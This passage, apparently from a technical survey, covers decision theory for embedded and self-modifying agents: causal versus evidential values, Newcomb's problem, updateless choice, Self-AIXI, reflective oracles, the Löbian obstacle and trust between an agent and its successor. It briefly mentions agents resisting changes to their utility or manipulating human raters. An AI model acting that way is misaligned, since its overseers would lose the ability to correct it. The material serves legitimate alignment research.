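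The agent has a pair of its own only if its code happens to contain one. Orseau and Ring give the example of a grid of cells, like Conway's Game of Life, where each cell switches on or off according to its neighbours. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy it, so the best first program may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

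But if there are no gliders, a heart that is a two-by-two square of live cells never changes under the Game of Life's rules. This square gets the maximum utility, although it contains nothing you could call a belief or a goal. In a harsher world the best program might have goals, but its utility would still depend only on whether its heart survived.

After the first step, it may also become unclear which cells are the agent. Its heart can drift from where it started, and u can even count live cells across the whole grid. Orseau and Ring suggest treating π_t as a window onto whatever part of the environment u evaluates.

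This defines the best program but doesn't show how to find it. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which would have to describe our universe. Hibbard adds that the framework provides no way to compute ρ because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes.

An agent inside the environment also changes it by calculating what to do. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by valuing every possible program from outside and picking the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself, but the agent can't do this. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may run into problems of self-reference.

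### Where the agent ends

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI is like Alexei, while any agent we could build would be more like Emmy.

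For an agent like Emmy, it's hard to say what counts as a self-modification. Everitt and colleagues' model separates actions in the world from changes to the agent. But an agent that writes itself a reminder on a piece of paper, or heats the room until its processor slows down, changes both the world and what it will do next. You can call the paper part of the agent's memory or part of its surroundings, and modification independence may hold under one description and fail under the other.

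The successor map T works whether or not anyone calls an action a self-modification, but it requires a way to identify who will act next. Copies make this difficult. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should choose as though it controlled both itself and another robot with the same code and experiences. The answer depends on where you draw the boundary around the agent.

One option is to set the boundary between agent and environment by definition. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as an automaton run by the environment's dynamics. The agent's internal state is a designated part of the environment's state, and it is finite, which limits what the agent can remember and compute.

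Even with a clear boundary, an agent that can predict its own action has trouble valuing the alternatives. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and is certain it will take the $10. If it values taking the $5 by conditioning on that action, it has to divide by a probability of zero.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may be absurd. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you're confident that you will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages your circuits. Going right would then be evidence that you had gone insane, so you expect it to turn out badly. That expectation shouldn't be your only reason for going left.

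Occasionally trying each action at random doesn't fully solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so the agent could learn from it that stealing is profitable. But if stealing were the agent's policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

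### Causal and evidential values

A Q-value for an embedded agent therefore depends on what the agent infers from its own actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare three ways to treat this inference. They add a hidden state s, which is fixed before the agent acts and may influence both its actions and its percepts. The belief ρ covers s, the agent's actions and its percepts. It gives every action a positive probability, so conditioning on an action never requires dividing by zero.

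The utility function scores each percept, and the agent adds up utilities over a fixed lifetime without discounting. For a policy π that chooses all the later actions, the three values of taking action a after history h are:

Causal: V_cau(ha) = Σ_e ρ(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + V_cau(hae)]

Action-evidential: V_aev(ha) = Σ_e ρ(e | ha) [u(e) + V_aev(hae)]

Policy-evidential: V_pev(ha) = Σ_e ρ(e | ha, π) [u(e) + V_pev(hae)]

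In the causal value, the notation do(a) means that the agent treats its action as set from outside, so the action is not evidence about s. The action-evidential value uses the next action as evidence about s, and the policy-evidential value also uses everything the agent would do later. All three values use past actions as evidence. A policy-causal value would equal the causal value, because setting the later actions from outside as well would give no evidence about s.

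Newcomb's problem shows the difference in a single choice. You can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and, before considering your choice, you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

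Taking one box has an evidential value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has an evidential value of 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. The causal value uses a 0.5 chance of a full box for either choice, so taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

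The two evidential values differ only when the agent has a later choice to make. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent has a parasite with probability 0.5. Seeing a doctor, who removes the parasite, lowers the agent's utility by 4. If the agent stays at home, an infection lowers its utility by 10. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten adds 1 and doesn't cause infection, but the parasite makes its hosts like cats. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

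If the agent stays at home, it meets a kitten with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it doesn't meet one, it must be infected. If it does, its chance of being infected is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.

A causal agent would pet the kitten, because petting adds 1 and has no effect on the agent's health. Staying at home is then worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1 − 10/6) = −4.4, so the agent sees the doctor, which is worth −4.

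An action-evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, since doing so is evidence that the agent is healthy and lowers its chance of infection from 1/6 to 1/21. Staying at home is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.29. The agent also sees the doctor.

A policy-evidential agent already counts it as good news that it would leave a kitten alone. To find its value for staying at home, we condition on the policy of answering "no" at the second step whatever happens. The three ways this can go have the following probabilities:

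- The agent is infected, meets no kitten and answers "no": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- The agent is infected, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- The agent is healthy, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

These probabilities add up to 0.62, of which 0.22 comes from cases where the agent is infected. Staying at home is therefore worth −10 × 0.22/0.62, or about −3.55, and the agent doesn't see the doctor.

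| Value function | Would it pet a kitten? | Value of staying at home | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | −4.4 | −4 | Doctor |
| Action-evidential | No | −4.29 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | No | −3.55 | −4 | Home |

Planning to ignore kittens doesn't cure the infection. If half of the agents that reason this way are infected, they lose 5 on average by staying at home.

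The result also depends on the probabilities assigned to answers that have no consequences. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but in the model it still answers "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5. If the probability of "no" were 0.9, the policy-evidential value of staying at home would be about −4.87, and the agent would see the doctor.

Two versions of Newcomb's problem show how these agents treat their successors. In the first, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it knows what is inside, taking both boxes scores higher on all three values. The policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box has a policy-evidential value of 990,000, but the successor wouldn't follow it, because if it saw a full box, it would prefer 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look. Good's theorem about free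 evidence doesn't apply, because what the agent would do with the evidence is linked to what is in the box.

In the second version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs, because the contract makes its successor take one box and the predictor will foresee this. It expects $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects $990,000 without the contract.

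Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent using it gets. By this standard the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents do badly in the parasite problem, so they conclude that neither approach is the final answer. Defenders of taking both boxes would reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when you choose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more.

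The causal value also has the weakness that it depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance in the environment. You can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or percept. The evidential values stay the same, but the causal value becomes equal to the action-evidential one, and the causal agent now takes one box. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing the uncertainty.

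None of the three values captures every link between an agent and its environment. If an agent plays against a copy of its own code, the copy will make the same choice as a matter of logic, although neither choice causes the other. Everitt and colleagues' graphs contain only causal links, so they omit this logical link.

### Counterfactual mugging

In all these examples, the agent still decides using everything it has observed. In 2009, Vladimir Nesov proposed a case in which doing so seems to be the problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails.

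Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. But once your successor knows the coin has landed tails, it knows it will never receive the 10,000, so paying would only cost it 100.

| Successor's policy after tails | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
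| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the letter game the selves had different utility functions, and in the umbrella example the fault gave them different beliefs. Here both selves want only money, and the successor's belief is the evaluator's belief conditioned on a true observation. The successor map T returns the same pair it was given. Yet the evaluator would give up almost 4,950 to replace this successor with a program that pays.

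The disagreement arises because the percept after heads depends on what the successor would do after tails. The evaluator averages over both outcomes of the coin flip, so it counts this effect. The successor assigns heads a probability of zero, so it ignores the effect. Treating the payment as evidence of the prize doesn't resolve the disagreement, because there is no prize after tails.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability q, then before the toss, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

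Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game with no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff makes it best for him to announce his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob says 0.5 each time and she loses 25 cents. So before the draw she would like to commit to hiding her card, even though she would save 25 cents by showing it if it turned out to be low.

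### Judging whole policies by the earlier belief

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the successor to do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to. The agent chooses a whole policy once, using the belief it had before any observations:

π* = argmax_π Σ_z ρ(z | π) u(z)

Here z is a complete history and u(z) is its total utility. The belief ρ(z | π) gives the probability of z if the agent's policy is π, so it allows for an environment that responds to the policy. After the coin lands tails, the agent looks up the action π* specifies for tails and pays, without recalculating the probability of heads.

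The same agent would take only one box in Newcomb's problem even after looking inside and seeing the million, so it has no reason to avoid looking. It would also hide its low card from Bob.

You can still give this agent Q-values. Let Q_0(h, a) be the highest value, judged before the first percept, of any policy that takes action a at history h. Then Q_0(tails, pay) is 4,950 and Q_0(tails, refuse) is 0. The subscript marks the time of evaluation, which can't be read from the pair κ alone because both selves have the same pair.

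These Q-values are harder to compute than ordinary ones, which you can find by working back from the last step and solving each branch separately. Here the value of the heads branch depends on the action in the tails branch, so in general you have to compare whole policies. With two actions and 20 possible histories, there are about a million policies.

The obvious objection to paying is that the successor would give up 100 knowing that the coin landed tails and that its payment will bring nobody 10,000. A defender can answer that agents who pay end up richer on average, but this shows only that it's good to be such an agent. The successor could accept that and still refuse. Whether it should pay depends on whether we ask which policy was best to adopt or which act is best now. A designer choosing a program before the toss only needs to answer the first question.

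The answer also depends heavily on the earlier belief. Refusing would be the better policy if that belief gave heads a probability below about 1 per cent. It would also be better if there might be a second predictor that also asks for 100 after tails but gives 10,000 after heads only to those who would refuse. If you can't tell the two predictors apart and think them equally likely, paying is worth 2,500 − 50 = 2,450 and refusing is worth 2,500. This is a milder form of Orseau and Ring's point that for every agent there is an environment that punishes it for being that agent.

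An updateless agent can still learn, because its policy can map different evidence to different actions. But it always weighs that evidence by its initial belief, and if that belief was poor, no later observation can lead the agent to replace it.

Uncertainty about mathematics causes another problem. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. Before calculating the digit, an agent might treat the two cases as equally likely. Afterwards, it knows that one of them was never possible, and it's unclear whether it should still choose as if both were equally likely. Demski and Garrabrant list the general problem of combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty as open.

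They also object that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world can't do this, because it keeps thinking of possibilities that its first belief left out. The original policy doesn't cover these possibilities, so when the agent meets one, it has to decide with the belief it has now.

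## Predicting and trusting a successor

To work out W_κ(h, κ′), the present self has to know what its successor will do. In the letter game this is easy, because the successor has only two letters to choose from and the program always runs. In a larger world, an agent may not know who its successor will be, and even if it does, it may be unable to predict its successor's choices.

Uncertainty about who the successor will be is the easier problem. Suppose the program that rewrites the payoffs runs with probability q. If the first self opens with A, the later self sends A if the program hasn't run, which is worth 10, and B if it has, which is worth −1. So opening with A is worth 10(1 − q) − q = 10 − 11q. Opening with B leads to BB in both cases and is worth 1. The first self should therefore open with A if q is below 9/11, or about 82 per cent. The successor map T now gives a probability for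 each possible pair, and the recursion averages over them. But the agent still has to work out what each possible successor would choose.

### Learning from past values

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considers an agent that could improve itself by acquiring more computing power. The agent can't evaluate this option by simulating its improved self in real time, because the simulation would need computing power it doesn't have yet. Hibbard's agent instead learns from what happened after its earlier actions.

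For each past step i, the agent adds up the discounted utility it has received from then until the present step t. It then scales the sum up to estimate what an endless future of the same quality would be worth:

past value at i = [u(h_i) + γu(h_{i+1}) + … + γ^{t−i}u(h_t)] / (1 − γ^{t−i+1})

With γ = 0.9, three steps of 0.6 each give (0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486) / (1 − 0.729) = 6, the same value the chess agent expected from playing on forever at 0.6 per step.

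The agent stores each past value beside the observation from that step. It then looks for the most probable program that could have produced this expanded record, h⁺, with short programs starting out more probable. The program predicts the value that will follow each possible action:

Q(h, a) = Σ_r P(next value = r | h⁺, a) r

The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The formula contains no later actions, so the agent doesn't need to assume anything about who will choose them. Suppose the chess agent has several times rented a faster processor for a long period, and has earned 0.8 a step with it and 0.6 without. The values in its record will be close to 8 after each rental began and close to 6 at other times. It can therefore expect about 8 from renting the processor again, without predicting its later moves.

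Hibbard mentions a finding that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches, so people can estimate how strong an improved program will be before they build it. His agent may also apply to itself what it has seen happen to other agents, because a short program that explains both its own improvements and theirs is more probable than two separate explanations.

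All the past values use the agent's own u, whatever its later selves wanted. If the program has rewritten the payoffs in many earlier rounds of the letter game, the past values after each opening A will be low, and the agent can learn to open with B without representing the later self's utility function. But if the program will run for the first time tonight, every past opening with A may have led to 10, and the agent will open with A again.

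Hibbard wanted to use this design for an agent that learns what people value, and to stop it from making people easier to please. The agent would compare how people before and after an action rate the same events, and record a value of 0 for the action if the ratings after it are higher. He also considered using people's ratings at one date and moving that date forward as time passes. But an agent that judges its next action by the ratings at the current date may try to keep that date fixed, much as the realistic agent resists a change of utility. Whether the recorded zeros would deter new kinds of manipulation depends on how well the agent generalises. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that they would, and suggested that safety arguments for learning systems may have to rely on statistical confidence.

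### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do later, and repeats the search after every percept. Self-AIXI, the agent in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), replaces this search with learning. It predicts its own later actions from its earlier ones.

It keeps two sets of weights. As in AIXI, w(ν | h) is the probability of each candidate environment ν, given the history. The other set, ω(π | h), gives the probability that the agent is following each candidate policy π. After every action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If ξ is the mixture of environments and ζ the mixture of policies, the Q-value is:

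Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_ν w(ν | h) Q^π_ν(h, a)

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. Its value formula uses the mixture ζ to predict later actions instead of maximizing over them. Each action the agent takes is at least as good, by its current estimates, as ζ's predicted actions are on average. The mixture then learns from that action, so its next prediction includes the improvement.

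Suppose Self-AIXI plays the letter game with its original payoffs and no program, and gives a weight of 0.1 to the policy of always sending A and 0.9 to the policy of always sending B. Opening with A is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, and opening with B is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent opens with B because it assigns a low probability to following an A with another A.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this formula uses the weights from before the present action. They think Catt and colleagues probably intended to update the weights on that action too. In the example, opening with A would then prove that the agent always sends A, so A would be worth 10 and B worth 1. The two versions differ in the same way as causal and evidential values, except that here the action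 is evidence about the agent itself.

Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### When self-prediction leads to good choices

Catt and colleagues' main theorem says that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value, both calculated with ξ, shrinks to zero along the histories that the agent produces. The theorem requires that the agent's own policy be one of the candidates, with a positive weight, and that the agent be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that whichever action the agent takes now, its shortfall from the best possible value afterwards is at most a constant factor times its shortfall after its usual action. The factor must be below 1/γ, or about 1.11 when γ = 0.9.

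They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this second condition except in some exotic cases. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

A condition like this is necessary because an agent can correctly predict everything it does and still be wrong about what it would do after a different first action. Suppose Self-AIXI plays the letter game repeatedly and has two hypotheses about its second letter. The first, with weight 0.1, is that it repeats its first letter. The second, with weight 0.9, is that it always sends B. The first hypothesis is true, since AA is better than AB and BB is better than BA.

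The agent again estimates that opening with A is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, while opening with B is worth 1 under both hypotheses. It opens with B and then sends B. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights don't change, and the next round goes the same way. The agent gets 1 in every round, although it would get 10 if it ever opened with A.

Kim and Lee avoid the second condition by making the agent explore. Suppose it picks each letter at random with probability 0.1, and both hypotheses allow for this. It will eventually open with A by accident, and will then probably send another A. That second A has probability 0.95 under the true hypothesis and 0.05 under the false one, so the weight of the true hypothesis rises from 0.1 to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. This is enough to make the agent open with A in the next round.

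Kim and Lee prove that with exploration the agent's value eventually stays within some ε of the best possible value. Frequent exploration limits how small ε can be, because every random action may be a mistake, but if the agent seldom explores, it learns little about what it would do in unfamiliar situations. With two actions and exploration one time in ten, their bound on the agent's prediction errors grows by a factor of 20 for each step away from its usual behaviour, or 8,000 for three steps. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

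Planning a few steps ahead can't always replace exploration. In the letter game, an agent that planned both letters would find AA at once, but the same problem could arise in a longer game, just beyond the agent's planning horizon. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents whose beliefs cover their own actions as well as their environment. It proves that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a prior favouring simple hypotheses with which such an agent never converges to the best long-term plan. Self-AIXI therefore doesn't always converge to AIXI.

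Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, also has no model of the environment. For each action, it directly predicts the total reward it will collect over the next H steps. It can't check a prediction until those steps have passed, so each of its predictors learns only from steps at least H apart.

These predictions depend on which policy produced the record. Suppose AIQI learns from the games of another agent that always sent B as its second letter. It will learn that opening with A leads to −1 and opening with B leads to 1, so it will open with B, even though it would have followed an A with another A itself. Kim and Lee prove that in some classes of environments, AIXI can learn to act optimally from a record that another policy produced, but AIQI can't.

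### Asking an oracle about yourself

The requirement that an agent's own policy be among its candidates is hard to satisfy, because the candidates determine the mixture ζ, and ζ determines what the agent does. If the candidates include only computable policies, the best response to a mixture of all of them may not be computable, and then it isn't a candidate. In game theory, this is called the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993 for players who have to predict one another. The problem is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

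Definite predictions can't always be correct. For example, a program can query a predictor about whether the program will send A with probability above 1/2, then send B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. A predictor that always gives the same answer to this query will be wrong.

A reflective oracle solves this by sometimes answering at random. You give it a program, an input, a possible output and a number p, and ask whether the program produces that output with a probability above p. The program may put questions to the same oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

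- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer yes or no at random, with any odds.

Suppose the oracle answers yes to the contrary program's question with probability r. The program then sends A with probability 1 − r. If this were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never send A. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always send A. So 1 − r has to be 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. If the threshold in the question were 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give r = 0.3, and the program would send A with probability 0.7.

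The oracle never states an exact probability, but an agent can estimate one as closely as it likes by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle answers as if the missing probability belonged to one or more of the possible outputs.

Agents with access to such an oracle can predict one another without endlessly simulating each other's simulations. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. They proved that players in an unknown game come to play approximate best responses to one another if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its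 current probability and acts on it for a while before picking again. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but without indicating how close the latest guess is. For instance, a program can guess whether a second program will ever stop by outputting "no" until the second program stops and "yes" from then on.

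Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't correctly formulate or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and respond optimally to their beliefs. They supply one, and extend the oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number. They explain why their result is compatible with earlier proofs that no such class of strategies could exist. Some of those proofs assumed that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic strategy in the class that only takes actions the randomising strategy is reasonably likely to take. A strategy that does the opposite of a different program at each step breaks this assumption. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of those programs, so it will eventually fail to match this strategy.

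Wyeth and colleagues then apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI and construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Their construction meets one of Catt and colleagues' two conditions, but they do not prove the other, the off-policy condition. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles in the same way to ensure that AIQI can represent the true consequences of its own behaviour.

All the players must consult the same oracle. This assumption is hard to justify for strangers who have never communicated, but Wyeth and colleagues think it is more reasonable when a single agent models itself. It should also be more reasonable for a chain of selves that run on the same machine. When several consistent sets of expectations are possible, the oracle selects one, so two selves with the same beliefs and utilities could assign different Q-values if they used different oracles, just as they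 could if they expected different equilibria.

### The Löbian obstacle

An oracle tells the agent what its successor will do. Without one, an agent that builds a successor to reason better than it does must trust choices it can't foresee. If it could predict every move of a stronger chess player, for example, it could play just as well itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff the Vingean principle that a theory of trust has to allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't predict, so the agent must rely on general facts about how the successor decides. Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this reasoning Vingean reflection.

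Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that rely on proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their 2013 draft, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The forum page *tiling agents* explains that in a proof-based setting, trusting later agents means being able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

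Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant and acts only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The argument for approving the successor would go like this:

1. The successor will open valve 7 only if it has proved in S that opening valve 7 is safe.
2. If S proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening it is safe.
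3. So if the successor opens valve 7, this will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It also has to prove the second step within S, even though that step seems obvious because the agent itself relies on S. The proof has to cover every action the successor might take, because the agent doesn't know which actions the successor will find proofs for.

Löb's theorem prevents this. For any statement P, if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. If the agent could prove the second step, S would therefore prove that opening valve 7 is safe, whether or not it is. The agent would need the same kind of proof for every other valve, including one that would flood the plant.

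The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that S proves "if S proves P, then P". It uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S proves L, then P."

1. If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L. Combining this with what L says, it proves P. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
2. Together with the assumption, this gives "if S proves L, then P". That sentence is L, so S has proved L.
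3. S can verify that it has proved L. By L, it then proves P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system S of this kind can't prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". S therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The agent could still check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts. It wouldn't need to trust S in general, because it would have a proof about the particular valve. But the successor would have to wait for the slower agent at every step. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't obviously help either, since a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time.

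A partial remedy is to use a series of systems. Let S₀ be an ordinary system, and let each system Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ with the added axiom that everything Sₙ proves is true. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁. The chain ends with an agent that uses S₀, which can't approve a successor that also uses S₀. The designers can start with a larger n, but each successor still has fewer axioms than the agent that built it, although the aim was to build better reasoners.

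Letting every self trust the next without a countdown can cause another problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose one of the selves has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If each self can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, each has a reason to leave it alone, and none of them ever presses it.

### Trusting what you will believe later

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that can't prove its successor's conclusions are true may still think they very probably are. To reason this way, it needs to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet settled, such as that a distant digit of π is even.

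Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them as it calculates more. The theory requires that no bookmaker whose strategy is simple enough to describe and compute can exploit the inductor. An ordinary Dutch book argument would be too demanding, because a bookmaker who had worked out every consequence of the inductor's beliefs could always win money from it.

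Let P_n be the inductor's probabilities on day n, and P_f(n) its probabilities on some later day f(n). By one of the theorems, as n grows, the probability P_n gives a sentence gets ever closer to the average, as estimated on day n, of the probability P_f(n) will give it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this isn't enough for trust. The random fault in the umbrella example also left the average unchanged. The average can even stay the same when you expect to be certain tomorrow but wrong, whether you become certain that the sentence is true or that it is false.

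The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. For a sentence φ and a threshold p, it states:

E_n[1(φ) × I(P_f(n)(φ) > p)] ≳ p × E_n[I(P_f(n)(φ) > p)]

E_n is the expectation according to today's beliefs, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it's false. The factor I is 0 if the later probability is at most p, and rises gradually to 1 as it goes from p to p + δ, where δ is small and positive. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

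For example, let p = 0.9 and suppose the inductor's expected value for I is 0.4. Its expected value for I times the truth value of φ (1 if true, 0 if false) must then be at least about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Dividing by 0.4 shows that the inductor considers φ at least about 90 per cent likely, given that its later self will be more than 90 per cent sure of φ.

The gradual threshold avoids another self-reference problem, which arises with the sentence "the later probability of this sentence will not be above 0.8". If the later probability were above 0.8, the sentence would be false, so in that case it would be a mistake to think it at least 80 per cent likely. The inductor's later probability for such a sentence settles very close to 0.8. If it is 0.8001 and δ is 0.05, I is 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002, so this case gets almost no weight. A reflective oracle randomises at the threshold for a similar reason.

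The theorem resembles the reflection principle, but it applies to a later self that has done more thinking, which need not be the same as conditioning on new observations. An agent would need this kind of trust if it planned to spend all night on a calculation. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, over a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and it allows an error of any size on any particular day. An agent deciding on day 50 whether to trust its successor can't tell from the theorem how large that day's error is.

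### Trusting what you will decide later

An agent can trust its successor's beliefs and still have good reason to distrust its choices. In the letter game, the later self would still send B after an opening A even if it knew everything about the line. Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its successor if, given the opportunity to make any of a particular set of modifications to the successor, the agent wouldn't prefer to make one. They point out that the same definition applies between people and AI systems. For example, an AI system that trusts the people who want to correct it has no reason to interfere with them.

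They sketch proofs that certain updateless agents trust themselves. In each case, the agent can take ordinary actions or actions that change how it will respond to some later observation. All the proofs assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent can be punished for what it does, such as walking east, but not for how it is written, such as in C++. The chess server that paid more to programs with a certified utility function would be unfair.

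The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, using its initial belief. For every policy that includes self-modifications, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without them. In a fair world the two policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles every later response in advance and so never has to trust a future decision.

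A more realistic agent decides how to respond to each observation when it arrives. It still uses its initial belief, but it has to predict its other responses. In an example based on an idea from Wei Dai, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one, loses its memory of the choice, and is asked to choose again. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn it $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent expects its other self to choose red with probability r, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore chooses red whenever r is above 2/3, and its other self may do the same. As with Self-AIXI in the letter game, the agent correctly predicts its own behavior but misses the best outcome. Such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself into one that chooses its whole policy at once.

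If we simply assume that the agent never falls into such traps, it follows that it won't want to modify itself. But as Demski and colleagues say, this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. In their more informative theorem, the agent knows its successor's decision rule without knowing what the rule will recommend. The argument compares a self-modification with the alternatives in four steps:

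1. By fairness, forcing the successor to give a certain response is worth the same as behaving identically and having a successor that gives that response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later response.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if the later response is "whichever one is part of the best combination", even if it doesn't yet know which response that is.
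4. By a weaker assumption about coordination, the successor's own decision rule will pick that response. The agent knows that its successor follows this rule, so it expects to do at least as well by leaving the successor alone.

The theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response, and that response can't be another self-modification. Demski and colleagues expect that later work could relax this limit considerably, but not remove it. An agent that makes a permanent change to itself never observes all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

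They consider the third step the weak point because it nearly violates the Vingean principle. Suppose the successor will choose among a hundred chess moves, and comparing them would show that the best has an expected utility of 7. The agent must expect at least 7 from the successor's choice before anyone has compared the moves. Its estimate of how good the move will be has to be as high as if it knew the move, although it doesn't have to know it.

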